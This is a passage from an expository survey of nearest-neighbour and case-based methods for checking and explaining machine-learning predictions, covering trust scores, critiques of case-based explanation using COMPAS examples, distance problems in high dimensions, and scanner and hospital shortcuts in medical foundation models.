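Under this condition, the correct label has a p-value of 5% or less in at most 5% of cases. (Strictly, the formula must also count the new case, which gives 91/751 instead of 90/750 in the example.) A program that lists every label with a p-value above 5% will therefore include the correct one at least 95% of the time. Credibility is the largest of the p-values, so it can't be lower than the correct label's p-value. If a hospital investigates every image with a credibility of 5% or less, it will therefore investigate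 at most 5% of ordinary images.

The guarantee doesn't establish how many unusual images this rule would catch or how likely a particular prediction is to be correct. A list that contains the right label 95% of the time may also contain several wrong ones, and the user doesn't know which label is right.

The 95% is also an average over all cases. If 900 of 1,000 patients are easy to diagnose and their lists include the right label 99% of the time, the overall figure can be 95% even though the lists for the other 100 include it only 59% of the time. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, acknowledge the same limitation in their own conformal method and warn that the threshold may be wrong when the data change. If a hospital buys a new scanner, calibration images from the old scanner are no longer exchangeable with images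 from the new one, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### How neighbour scores compare with model confidence now

Later comparisons have mostly favoured softmax confidence. They usually report AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores, including the trust score, on six collections of medical images. None consistently beat softmax confidence. The trust score did well on four collections but significantly worse on chest X-rays and images of kidney cells. In both, the network's representation mixed cases from different classes. The kidney-cell network was right only 66% of the time, so the trust score was least useful where doctors would most have needed a warning. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) found that none of the other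 methods it tested beat softmax across a realistic range of causes of error.

Recent results are similar. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each image was from the average of its predicted class, which is simpler than looking for neighbours but uses the same kind of information. The distance had an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence. Combining the distance with softmax confidence and entropy, a related measure, gave 0.881, so adding the distance lowered the score.

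Shin and Kim made a much larger comparison, using five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested the networks on blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs, unusually difficult photographs, and drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects. The table gives the average AUC for three of the networks.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Trust score | Neighbour distance, ignoring labels | Shin and Kim's combined score |
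|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8262 | 0.4939 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8357 | 0.5251 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8073 | 0.6837 | 0.8406 |

The third column of scores comes from Deep kNN, which is not Papernot and McDaniel's method despite the similar name. It measures how close the nearest training images are, regardless of their labels. On two of the networks it was little better than guessing, or slightly worse. The labels matter because an image can closely resemble the training data and still be misclassified. The trust score uses the labels and did far better, but it did worse than softmax confidence on all three networks.

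Across all five networks and 77 test conditions, the trust score matched or beat softmax confidence on AUC in only 17 of 385 comparisons. Its worst result was on the difficult photographs with the ResNet-50 network, where its AUC was 0.42, against 0.55 for confidence. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than chance, so trusting the predictions with the lowest scores would have worked better there than trusting those with the highest.

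The trust score did better on another measure, which penalises an error more heavily the higher it ranks. This matters when a system automatically accepts only its best-supported predictions. On this measure, the trust score matched or beat softmax confidence in 130 of the 385 comparisons. With a network called Swin-B, it beat softmax confidence on average for every type of altered image. The better choice therefore depends on the network and on how many predictions a user intends to accept, but softmax confidence is the better default for someone who has to choose without testing.

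### Why a second opinion often adds little

Shin and Kim's explanation is that training already separates images of different classes in the network's activations, and the last layer calculates its confidence from those activations. A score that measures whether the query is closer to its predicted class than to others in the same activations therefore mostly repeats information that the confidence already contains. This weakens the original argument for using neighbours with images, because the network itself determines which images count as neighbours.

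For their small datasets in 2018, Jiang and colleagues measured distances in the original features, so the neighbours were a more independent check. The comparisons by Gogulapati and by Shin and Kim all use images, so they don't overturn those results. The trust score may still be useful for a table of patient records with a few dozen measurements each.

Shin and Kim also used neighbours to improve on softmax confidence. Their method, CANARY, removes the directions in which the activations vary most, because these mainly separate the classes. In what remains, it measures the distance from the query to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. It converts this distance to a percentile and combines it with softmax confidence, which usually gets most of the weight. The combination matched or beat softmax confidence on AUC in 379 of 385 comparisons. Most of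 the gains were small, as the last column of the table shows, and the largest were for networks whose softmax confidence was least reliable.

A separate signal is most valuable when something has made the network's confidence misleading. Kalita and Singh tested whether predictions stayed the same after small changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or blur. This stability measure was worse than softmax confidence at finding errors on ordinary images, but better at distinguishing ordinary images from adversarial ones, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.37 for confidence. It doesn't use neighbours, but the result fits Papernot and McDaniel's finding that neighbours in earlier layers can sometimes reveal an attack.

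CANARY can't detect an error if the network's activations for an image resemble those of a typical member of the wrong class. The nearest training images would then all belong to that class, and the agreement score would be 100%. Other scores based on those activations have the same problem.

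## The view that similar cases describe a prediction without justifying it

The trust score and similar measures use neighbours to assess another model's prediction. In *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Jonathan Dodge (2022) objects to presenting such neighbours as an explanation unless the model is k-NN or something like it. Dodge's reasons include evidence that users dislike these explanations and doubts about what the distance between cases measures, but Dodge suggests that misrepresenting how the model works might be a sufficient objection by itself.

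Borrowing a term from Kulesza and colleagues, Dodge calls an explanation sound if it contains "nothing but the truth" about a system. A logistic regression predicts reoffending by adding up weighted features, without looking up any past defendants, so presenting a few of them as the reason for its prediction would be unsound. Dodge called this "lying to people" when answering a question after a talk. The explanation would be sound for k-NN, which predicts from similar past cases, but few people use k-NN. In 2021 figures from Kaggle, a site that runs data-science competitions, it accounted for at most 3.3% of entries.

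How misleading the display is depends on its wording. In one of Dodge's examples, an insurer tells a customer that its decision "was based on thousands of similar cases" and describes Claire, a 38-year-old driver who later had an accident. This wording presents the cases as the cause of the decision. Another example is a statement that the training data contained 10 people identical to a defendant called Iliana, 6 of whom reoffended. That statement is true whatever model made the prediction, and it misleads only readers who assume that the model counted those 10 people. Many would assume this if the statement were labelled an explanation.

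### Cases that contradict the prediction

The example of Iliana comes from an experiment by Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS records of defendants in Florida, using race, age, type of charge, number of prior convictions, and whether the person had any juvenile convictions. They grouped the values into bands, which left 200 possible profiles for 4,222 people in the training data, or about 21 people per profile. Most new defendants therefore had exact matches, and the program reported how many of those matches had the predicted label.

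Dodge and Burnett (2020) give two of the results in *Position*, an earlier paper on measuring the quality of explanations. The model predicted "likely to reoffend" for both defendants. One had 151 exact matches, of whom 93 had reoffended (61%). The other had 8, of whom 2 had reoffended (25%). Dodge and Burnett call the second explanation self-refuting, because most of the matches meant to support the prediction had not reoffended.

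This was not a rare accident. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label. For 24%, the share was between 45% and 55%, which hardly supports either answer. (The two groups overlap.)

Such contradictions can arise because the regression gives each feature value a single weight, learned from everyone in the training data. Eight people with an unusual profile have little influence on those weights. If each of their features is associated with high risk, the model can predict that they will reoffend even though most of them did not.

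The display is a defective account of how the regression reached its answer, but it may still provide valuable information about the prediction. The matches are identical to the defendant on every recorded feature, so their outcomes directly estimate the chance that someone with this profile will reoffend. If only 25% of 151 such people had reoffended, a judge would have good reason to reject the prediction.

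Two out of eight is a much weaker warning. Even if 60% of people with this profile reoffend, a group of eight will contain two or fewer reoffenders about 5% of the time. With up to 200 profiles, a few small groups are likely to contradict a correct model by chance, so the number of matches matters as much as the percentage. Comparing the model's error rate on the 16% of defendants with its error rate on the others would show how useful the warning is.

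Low agreement can also help people notice unfair predictions. Dodge and colleagues found 23 test cases in which changing only the defendant's race would have changed the prediction. All were close to the decision boundary, and the model's confidence in them averaged 52%. They expected a low share of matching labels to reveal such cases.

Dodge and Burnett recommend that designers look for more evidence if the share is near 50%, and look for the reason if the cases contradict the prediction. But more cases will help with a near-even share only if the group is small. If the recorded features leave the outcome close to even, a thousand matches will still split almost evenly.

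Rewording the display can also hide the contradiction. Suppose that 20 of 80 matching people reoffended. Dodge and Burnett describe a deliberately bad design that mentions only the 20. This display can never contradict a prediction of reoffending, because it leaves out the 60 who did not reoffend. KLEOR has the same limitation because it displays only a case with the predicted label. A display that sometimes contradicts the prediction at least gives the user a chance to notice a problem.

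### How much evidence is enough

Dodge also argues that similar cases fail to meet the burden of proof, calling them "weak evidence attempting to support a strong claim". Courts have several standards of proof, from reasonable suspicion, through a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Someone assessing a classifier may want to know whether it is fit for its purpose, which Dodge considers a strong claim that may need strong evidence. A few supporting examples or failures can't prove or disprove that claim, since even a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time makes mistakes.

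But evidence can support a claim without proving it, and Dodge accepts that absolute certainty is unattainable. The dispute is over which claim the cases support, and how strongly. "This person is more likely than not to reoffend" is a much weaker claim than "this program is fit to advise judges".

The 93 reoffenders among 151 matches are reasonable evidence for the weaker claim. Allowing for chance, the reoffending rate for that profile is probably between 54% and 69%. This meets the standard of more likely than not, but it is far from proof beyond a reasonable doubt. For the profile with 2 reoffenders among 8, the plausible range is 7% to 59%, which is too wide to show whether reoffending is more likely than not. Neither group is much evidence of whether the program is fit to advise judges. Its overall accuracy of about 67% is more relevant.

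The value of a precedent also depends on how easily the program could have found one for a wrong prediction. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time. At the rates Prakken and Ratsma reported for their sample of 500 telephone customers, finding a binding precedent raises the probability that a prediction is correct to about 84%. At their rates for all 7,032 customers, the probability rises only to 80.5%. Dodge's description of cases as weak evidence fits the result for all customers well, but fits the sample result less well.

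### Two meanings of justification

Dodge says that similar cases describe a decision but don't justify it, and illustrates this with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly answered, "That's where the money is." This answer describes banks, while "I wanted the money in the bank" would explain how he reached the decision. To justify the decision, Sutton would have to give a reason why it is good for him to want to rob banks.

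This sense of justification demands more than a reason to believe an answer, and it suits decisions better than factual predictions. If a program labels a tumour malignant, similar tumours that pathologists found to be malignant are a reason to believe the label, and nobody needs to argue that the tumour ought to be malignant. But if a judge uses a prediction of reoffending to refuse bail, the defendant can ask whether it is right to jail someone on those grounds, and the outcomes of past defendants don't settle that question.

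Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, make a similar distinction. They define justifications as descriptions of the norms and values guiding a system's use, and argue that people affected by its decisions need these as well as descriptive explanations. They accept that descriptive methods may suit fields with objective answers, such as medical imaging. One of their examples is a planned Austrian system for rating jobseekers' employability to help counsellors choose support for them. Showing a jobseeker similar people who had failed to find work might support a low rating, but it would not justify using the rating to decide how much help that person should get.

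Dodge claims that similar cases only describe a prediction, and cites *Evaluating XAI*, in which van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of advice on insulin doses. They concluded that examples give details relevant to a single decision but not the system's rationale. This supports Dodge's argument that cases reveal little about how a model works, but cases could still provide evidence about whether the advice is correct.

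### Replies to the soundness objection

In *Case-Based Explanation*, Leake (2022) replies to Dodge by separating trust in an answer from trust in a system. Past cases can support an answer without showing how the system reached it, provided that their labels are accurate and similar problems tend to have similar solutions. Leake thinks that trust in the system requires the program to retrieve cases using the factors that influenced the model. The "twin" systems surveyed by Keane and Kenny (2019), which pair a neural network with a case-based program, are designed to do this.

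Leake's conditions exclude some of the cases Dodge criticises. Accidents are partly random, so Claire's accident is weak evidence about another driver with a similar record, and Leake agrees that the customer should be sceptical. It is also doubtful that precedents can justify predictions of reoffending, given how often the COMPAS cases conflicted in van Woerkom and colleagues' analysis.

A more direct response is to let the cases make the prediction. The program could drop the regression and predict whichever label most of the defendant's exact matches had. Its explanation would then be sound, and would no longer contradict the prediction when there were exact matches. For the defendant with 151 matches, the prediction and the display would stay the same, and the evidence that this person will reoffend would be no stronger, even though the explanation had become sound.

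The prediction for the defendant with eight matches would change to "not likely to reoffend". That might be less accurate, because it would depend on eight people instead of a regression fitted to thousands. The gynaecology study in Oxford did not lose accuracy in this way, because its nearest-neighbour method was at least as accurate as the alternatives.

The other response is to keep the regression and present the cases as a check on its prediction. A screen could state that the program used a different method and that 2 of the 8 people with the same recorded features reoffended. This avoids a false claim about what caused the prediction. A low share is then a conflict between the cases and the regression, which the user can investigate.

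Dodge prefers explanations that refer to the decision boundary. For example, an explanation can state that the program would have predicted reoffending if the defendant had been between 30 and 39 years old. This accurately describes the model, but it would be just as accurate if the model were wrong about defendants in that age group. It contains no real outcomes, so it can't replace similar cases as a check on whether the prediction is correct.

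### Unavailable and private data

Even a suitable precedent is no use if the program can't show it. Dodge points out that case-based explanation requires access to the training data and permission to display it. Access is easiest when the data are in a table. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on a vast amount of text, and designers who use such a model may not be able to search its training data easily, or at all.

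Privacy is a problem even when the program removes names. Details such as gender, race, date of birth and location may together identify someone. Dodge imagines a delivery robot that makes a mistake with a package for a customer called Alice, and asks whether Alice should be able to see information about earlier deliveries to other people. The answer might differ if Alice were one of the robot's developers.

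Leake replies that privacy has received relatively little research and that other kinds of explanation have drawbacks too, such as revealing a company's commercially valuable findings. Neither point solves the privacy problem. Showing only totals would protect people better than showing individual records, but if all eight people with a certain profile reoffended, anyone who knew that a particular person was among them would learn that this person had reoffended. Totals also remove much of the appeal of precedents in medicine, where a doctor could read an earlier patient's record and dispute the comparison.

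Presenting cases as a check makes both restrictions easier to satisfy. With k-NN, a hospital would have to show the cases that voted on the prediction. Cases that did not produce the prediction don't have to come from the training data, so the hospital could use a separate collection of patients who had agreed to let doctors see their records. These patients would also provide a more independent check, because the model would not have learned from them.

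### Neighbours with too many features

Predicting with k-NN makes the neighbours a sound explanation, but not necessarily one that people can understand. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that a list of neighbours can be impractical when each has hundreds or thousands of features and their relative importance is unclear. A doctor who receives five patient records with 800 measurements each has the complete grounds for the prediction but may not be able to tell which measurements matter.

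Barceló and colleagues study two smaller kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of the query's feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Their example has three yes-or-no features, which could stand for fever, cough and a positive test. Suppose the stored cases cover every combination, and the label is "infected" only for people with a positive test and at least one of the two symptoms. For someone with neither symptom and a negative test, the negative test is a sufficient reason for "not infected", and so is the absence of both symptoms. Neither includes an unnecessary feature, but the negative test is smaller because it uses one feature instead of two.

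A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the query that receives a different label, preferably with the smallest change possible. In the original example with six drinkers, 1-NN labels the 80 kg person who drank 9 units "over" because A is the nearest case. If this person had been just over 1 kg heavier and had drunk about a quarter of a unit less, B would have been nearest and the label would have been "under". A list of neighbours doesn't directly show how small a change would alter the label.

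Barceló and colleagues also give an example with handwritten digits. A 1-NN classifier correctly labels an image "4" because its nearest neighbour is a 4. Changing 13 of its 784 black-and-white pixels makes a 9 the nearest neighbour. These pixels are where the shapes of the two digits differ, so they help explain why the classifier chose "4" over "9".

Finding the smallest explanation can be difficult even though k-NN itself is simple. In the table, "fast" means that, for a fixed k, the computing time grows at a manageable rate as the data grow, and "hard" means that no known method is fast in every case.

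| Distance | Find the closest counterfactual | Check a sufficient reason, k = 1 | Check a sufficient reason, k = 3 or more | Find the smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Manhattan | Hard | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Hamming (yes-or-no features) | Hard | Fast | Hard | Hard |

Hard problems are often manageable at moderate sizes. In tests with k = 1, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations on a laptop in under two minutes for data with hundreds of features and thousands of cases.

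These explanations suit a table of 800 blood measurements better than a picture of a digit, which most people can compare with its neighbour at a glance. They also describe only what the classifier would do. A sufficient reason guarantees that k-NN will give the same label, even if that label is wrong. The altered digit is not a precedent, because nobody wrote it or recorded which number it was meant to be.

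## Whether the distance picks out cases that are relevantly alike

If k-NN makes the prediction, citing the neighbours is a truthful explanation of it, but the distance still determines which cases count as neighbours. A past case supports a prediction only if it is like the new case in what affects the outcome. Dodge doubts that a small distance shows this, especially when the recorded features are incomplete.

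### Missing and badly scaled features

The invented data on drinkers have so far covered only weight and units of alcohol. Suppose they also show how long each person had been drinking, which matters because the body breaks down alcohol over time. The person in the query took 6 hours to drink 9 units. The table's fifth column adds this feature, scaled so that 0 to 10 hours becomes 0 to 1. The last column uses only the original two features but assumes that someone mistyped the heaviest drinker's 20 units as 200.

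| Past case | Hours | Label | Distance: weight and units | Distance: weight, units and hours | Distance: weight and units, with the typing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | over | 0.071 | 0.406 | 0.050 |
| B | 6 | under | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.100 |
| C | 3 | over | 0.141 | 0.332 | 0.100 |
| D | 5 | under | 0.158 | 0.187 | 0.052 |
| E | 2 | over | 0.200 | 0.447 | 0.200 |
| F | 5 | under | 0.350 | 0.364 | 0.039 |

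With two features, A is the best precedent, and the five nearest people vote three to two for "over". Adding hours as a third feature moves A from first place to fifth, because A drank much faster than the person being predicted, and the vote becomes three to two for "under".

The typing error also reverses the vote, although it concerns someone who isn't in the table. Scaling divides by the range, so a range of 200 units instead of 20 makes every scaled difference in alcohol a tenth as large. The nearest neighbour is now F, who had drunk 2 units.

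Dodge contrasts chess, where the position of the pieces captures what matters, with car insurance. The description of Claire, the driver in the insurer's explanation, gives her age and driving record but not her drinking habits or her willingness to take risks. Because case-based explanations depend on distance, Dodge expects missing features to harm them more than other kinds of explanation.

A logistic regression can't use a missing feature either, and the outcomes of many cases that match the query exactly on the recorded features still give a fair estimate of the odds. The missing feature is a bigger problem for the claim that any one precedent resembles the query.

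Expert knowledge can improve the choice of features. *Similarity measures and attribute selection for case-based reasoning* (Feuillâtre, Auffret and colleagues, 2020) used records of 138 patients who had received a new heart valve through a blood vessel. For this procedure, doctors must choose the route to the heart and the type of valve. The researchers drew up a decision tree for each kind of decision from clinical guidelines and expert advice, then used the trees to select and weight the features. Two patients can therefore be similar for one decision and different for the other.

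Compared with a standard distance, this raised sensitivity (recall) from 0.53 to 0.88 for the route and from 0.79 to 0.94 for the valve. But the labels were doctors' choices, and the trees summarise how doctors make those choices. The result therefore shows that the distance reflects clinical reasoning, but it doesn't show that the choices were best for the patients.

### Distances in many dimensions

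Recording more features doesn't necessarily help, because with enough of them every stored case can be almost equally far from the query. *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) proved that this happens under a broad set of conditions and found that it can appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

The simplest example has unrelated features that each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature adds to the squared distance, so the average squared distance grows in proportion to the number of features, m. Its random variation grows only in proportion to √m, because large and small differences partly cancel out. Taking the square root gives distances that vary around a typical value of about √(2m) with a standard deviation of about 0.87, however many features there are. The table gives approximate distances from a typical query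 to the nearest and farthest of 1,000 cases.

| Features | Nearest | Farthest | Farthest divided by nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.9 | 47.5 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 138.6 | 144.2 | 1.04 |

The nearest neighbour can still be meaningful when the ratio is close to 1. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) shows that a search can reliably find the right neighbour even as the relative differences between distances shrink towards zero. For example, a case that shared 1,000 of the query's 10,000 feature values would be about 134 away. That is only 3% closer than the nearest of the others, but random variation would rarely erase that difference.

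The situation is worse if only a few features matter. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 affect the diagnosis. A past patient who matched the query exactly on those 10 would typically be 141.35 away, compared with 141.42 for a patient chosen at random. That difference of 0.07 is negligible when distances vary by 0.87, so the program would have almost no tendency to pick the patient who was alike in every relevant way.

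Real features are usually related. If all 10,000 were copies of one measurement, every distance would be 100 times the difference in that measurement, and the ratio of farthest to nearest would be the same as with one feature. Less extreme cases are common, such as when a patient turns slightly during an X-ray and thousands of pixels change together. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, study data in which hidden quantities influence the recorded features. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) suggests that such structure may explain why k-NN is often reasonably accurate on data with many features.

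But having few underlying quantities makes the distances more distinct without making them relevant. If the quantity that varies most is the angle of the patient's body, the nearest neighbours will be patients who lay at the same angle.

### Weights taken from a neural network

Features can also be weighted by how much they affect the model's predictions. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) surveys twin systems, in which a k-NN program searches a neural network's training data for precedents and weights the features by their importance to the network. If location affects the network's estimate of a house price more than floor space does, location also counts for more in the search for similar houses. The weights can be the same for every query, or they can vary to reflect that floor space, for example, might matter more in a city than in a village.

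Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, developed a method that compares cases by their features' contributions to the prediction. In the simplest version, a contribution is a feature's value multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two units, with weights of 5 and 0.1. The query's activations are (0.9, 0.2), past case P's are (0.8, 0.9) and past case Q's are (0.5, 0.2). Q is closer to the query by activations, at a distance of 0.40 against 0.71 for P. The contributions are (4.5, 0.02) for the query, (4.0, 0.09) for P and (2.5, 0.02) for Q. P is closer by contributions, at 0.50 against 2.00 for Q, because its large difference from the query in activations was on a unit that hardly affects the prediction.

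Kenny and Keane measured how often k-NN gave the same answer as the network. On seven tabular datasets, agreement averaged 91.1% with unweighted features and 99.0% with their best method. On image data, agreement was 84.9% with distances based on activations, the kind Caruana and colleagues had proposed, and 99.6% with distances based on contributions.

Two features of the experiment favoured high agreement. Kenny and Keane first removed the training cases that the network had misclassified, so every remaining label matched the network's prediction. (With those cases left in, agreement was lower but the methods ranked in the same order.) They also calculated each case's contributions to its own predicted class, so the class can partly be inferred from them. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) write in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that the method finds neighbours that the network assigns to the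 same class as the query. The 99.6% therefore shows that k-NN can imitate the network, which is what the experiment was designed to measure, but it isn't evidence that the network is right.

In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, the network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The three nearest neighbours are all 0s that look rather like 6s, which helps to explain the mistake. The neighbours do no harm here because anyone can see that the query is a 6. But if the network made the same kind of mistake on a scan that the user couldn't interpret, the method would produce three precedents for the wrong diagnosis and an agreement score of 100%.

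A distance that matches the network more closely therefore reveals more about the network, but it also makes the neighbours' outcomes less likely to differ from its prediction. Neighbours chosen by the original features, or by what a doctor considers important, are a more independent check.

### Testing the similarity measures

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 similarity measures on images, text and tables, and set three minimum requirements.

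The model randomisation test compares how a trained network and one with random weights rank the training cases. If the rankings are nearly the same, the measure does not reflect what the network has learned. The identical class test checks whether the most similar training case has the predicted label. For the identical subclass test, the researchers randomly merged the original classes into two and trained a model to tell the two apart. A cat and a frog might now share a label, but the most similar case to a cat should still be a cat.

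The table gives results for five of the measures, averaged over the experiments.

| Measure | Depends on the model? | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, original features | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | Not reliably | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
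| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

A gradient here is a list of numbers showing how the error on a case would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists and ignores their size. Influence functions estimate how removing a training case would affect the error on the query. Influence functions did badly because a few training cases had very large gradients and ranked as most relevant to many queries.

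Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients because it did best. But the class test rewards any measure that confirms the prediction, including a wrong one. For logistic regression, they show that the measure equals

cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′),

where x and x′ are the features of the query and the past case. The lists r and r′ are the predicted probabilities minus the label, with the prediction standing in for the query's unknown label.

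Suppose a model gives a drinker a 70% chance of being over the limit and so predicts "over". Then r = (0.7 − 1, 0.3 − 0) = (−0.3, 0.3). For any past case labelled "over", r′ also has a negative number followed by a positive one of the same size, so cos(r, r′) is 1. For any past case labelled "under", the signs are reversed and cos(r, r′) is −1. If all the features are positive, cos(x, x′) is positive too, and every "over" case ranks above every "under" case. If the model had predicted "under", the order would be reversed. An agreement score based on these neighbours would always be 100%, so it could not help anyone judge whether the prediction was correct.

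Failing the randomisation test is a serious fault in a distance if the neighbours are meant to show how the network works. It matters much less if they are meant to check the network's answer, because a distance that doesn't depend on the network can't be affected by its mistakes.

The subclass test is closer to what a doctor needs. A malignant tumour of one type is a poor precedent for calling a tumour of another type malignant, even though the labels match. Hanawa and colleagues used only queries that the model had classified correctly, yet even the best measure chose the wrong subclass about a quarter of the time. Later researchers have kept both label tests as minimum requirements. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that, with ten equally common classes, choosing at random would pass either test only 10% of the time.

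### Matching on a scanner or a background

A network can learn a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany a label in the training data but has no proper connection with it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives examples including the background behind a bird, a surgeon's ink marks around a mole, and chest drains or left-and-right markers in X-rays. Two images may then be neighbours in the network's activations because both contain ink marks, rather than because their moles are alike.

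Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, separate two properties of an explanation that can be confused when a model relies on shortcuts. An explanation is causally valid if the feature it highlights really influences the prediction. It has causability if it gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding. A network that relies on artefacts at the edge of a slide could have a causally valid explanation that is clinically useless. Innani and colleagues argue that clinical trust requires both properties.

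If the shortcut is visible, faithful neighbours can help expose it, because a doctor may notice that all five moles have ink around them. Differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue are harder to notice. Researchers have measured how these differences affect pathology foundation models, which are networks trained on huge collections of slides to turn images of tissue into general-purpose representations.

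de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in ten such models. In nine of the models, neighbours were more likely to share the query's medical centre than its type of cancer. The researchers also looked at k-NN's errors on two cancers for which they had images from all five centres. If the centre had no effect, 20% of the neighbours with the wrong label would come from the query's own centre. In a model called Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

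Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 models on images of tumours and normal tissue. For each image, they compared its distance to similar tissue from other centres with its distance to different tissue from the same centre. The table's last column gives the share of images for which the different tissue was at least as close. The other columns show how accurately k-NN identified the tissue and the centre.

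| Model | Tissue identified | Centre identified | Different tissue from the same centre at least as close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Hibou-L identifies the tissue well because the nearest images usually come from the same centre and show the same tissue. This works as long as the files contain both tumour and normal tissue from each centre. If a centre had contributed only tumours, the nearest neighbours of a normal image from that centre would probably all be tumours, and they would agree on the wrong label. High accuracy on the existing files would not reveal this problem.

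*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that being able to identify the hospital doesn't prove that a model's predictions rely on it. It describes an experiment in which Zhang altered the representations from UNI to hide the hospital. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the information about disease was therefore separate from the information about the hospital. A classifier can learn to use only the information about disease, but ordinary distance counts both, so precedents may be misleading even when the prediction is sound.

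Hospitals also differ in the patients they treat and the severity of their illnesses, so some of the similarity between cases from the same hospital may be medically relevant. Scanning the same tissue on different machines removes this ambiguity. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) did this and found that slides grouped by scanner instead of by specimen in four of the five models it plotted.

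### Two recent tests of medical retrieval

Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, tested whether such models could find useful precedents for rare tumours. A pathologist selects a region of a slide, and the program searches the department's past cases for similar tissue. The archive held 137 cases of 12 types. With the best of four models, the first case retrieved had the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time, and at least one of the first five did 81.3% of the time. (These figures give each type of tumour equal weight.)

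The search sometimes succeeded even with few precedents. For two types with only two cases each, every model ranked the one other example in the archive first, but no model did so for a third type with two cases. The program's similarity score partly distinguished correct matches from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.754.

All the slides came from the same model of scanner, so differences between scanner models can't have influenced the choice of neighbours. But the test doesn't show how well the method would work on an archive from several hospitals.

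Retrieval was much less successful in a study of computed tomography (CT) scans. Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, gave five models a chest scan with a particular abnormality and 100 others, only one of which had the same abnormality. The best model, VoxelFM, ranked that scan among the first ten 13.3% of the time, compared with 10% for choosing at random.

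VoxelFM's representations contained information about the abnormalities, but the distance gave it too little weight. Small classifiers trained on its representations of scans from the same collection reached an average AUC of 0.870. Moreno-Aguado and colleagues suggest that scans may match on the scanner and its settings instead of the medical findings, though they did not test this. The choice of query may also explain some of the difference between the two studies. The pathologists searched with a piece of the tumour, while the CT models compared whole scans, in which an abnormality may occupy very little space.

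A hospital could check its own system for the same problem by listing each neighbour's hospital and scanner. It could also repeat the search using only cases from elsewhere. If the neighbours' diagnoses then changed, the original matches would be doubtful.

### Networks that predict from example parts

Prototype networks compare cases as part of making a prediction, so they don't need a separate program to look up cases. Kenny and Keane describe an early version by Oscar Li and colleagues that compares an image with learned prototypes. It worked well on handwritten digits but reportedly failed on the more varied images of CIFAR-10. Chaofan Chen and colleagues developed a version whose prototypes correspond to parts of real training images.

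Suppose such a network has learned one part for the open top of a 4, one for the closed loop of a 9 and one for the vertical stroke they share. It scores each digit by multiplying the query's similarity to each of that digit's parts by a learned weight and adding the results. If the query's similarity is 0.9 to the open top (weight 3), 0.3 to the loop (weight 3) and 0.8 to the stroke (weight 1), the score for "4" is 0.9 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.5. The score for "9" is 0.3 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.7, so the network predicts "4".

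Showing the open top and its similarity meets Dodge's demand for a sound explanation, because both helped produce the answer. But in 2019, Kenny and Keane considered these networks hard to train and less accurate than standard ones. The design also doesn't prevent shortcuts. A prototype could be an ink mark, in which case the explanation would accurately describe a bad reason for the answer.

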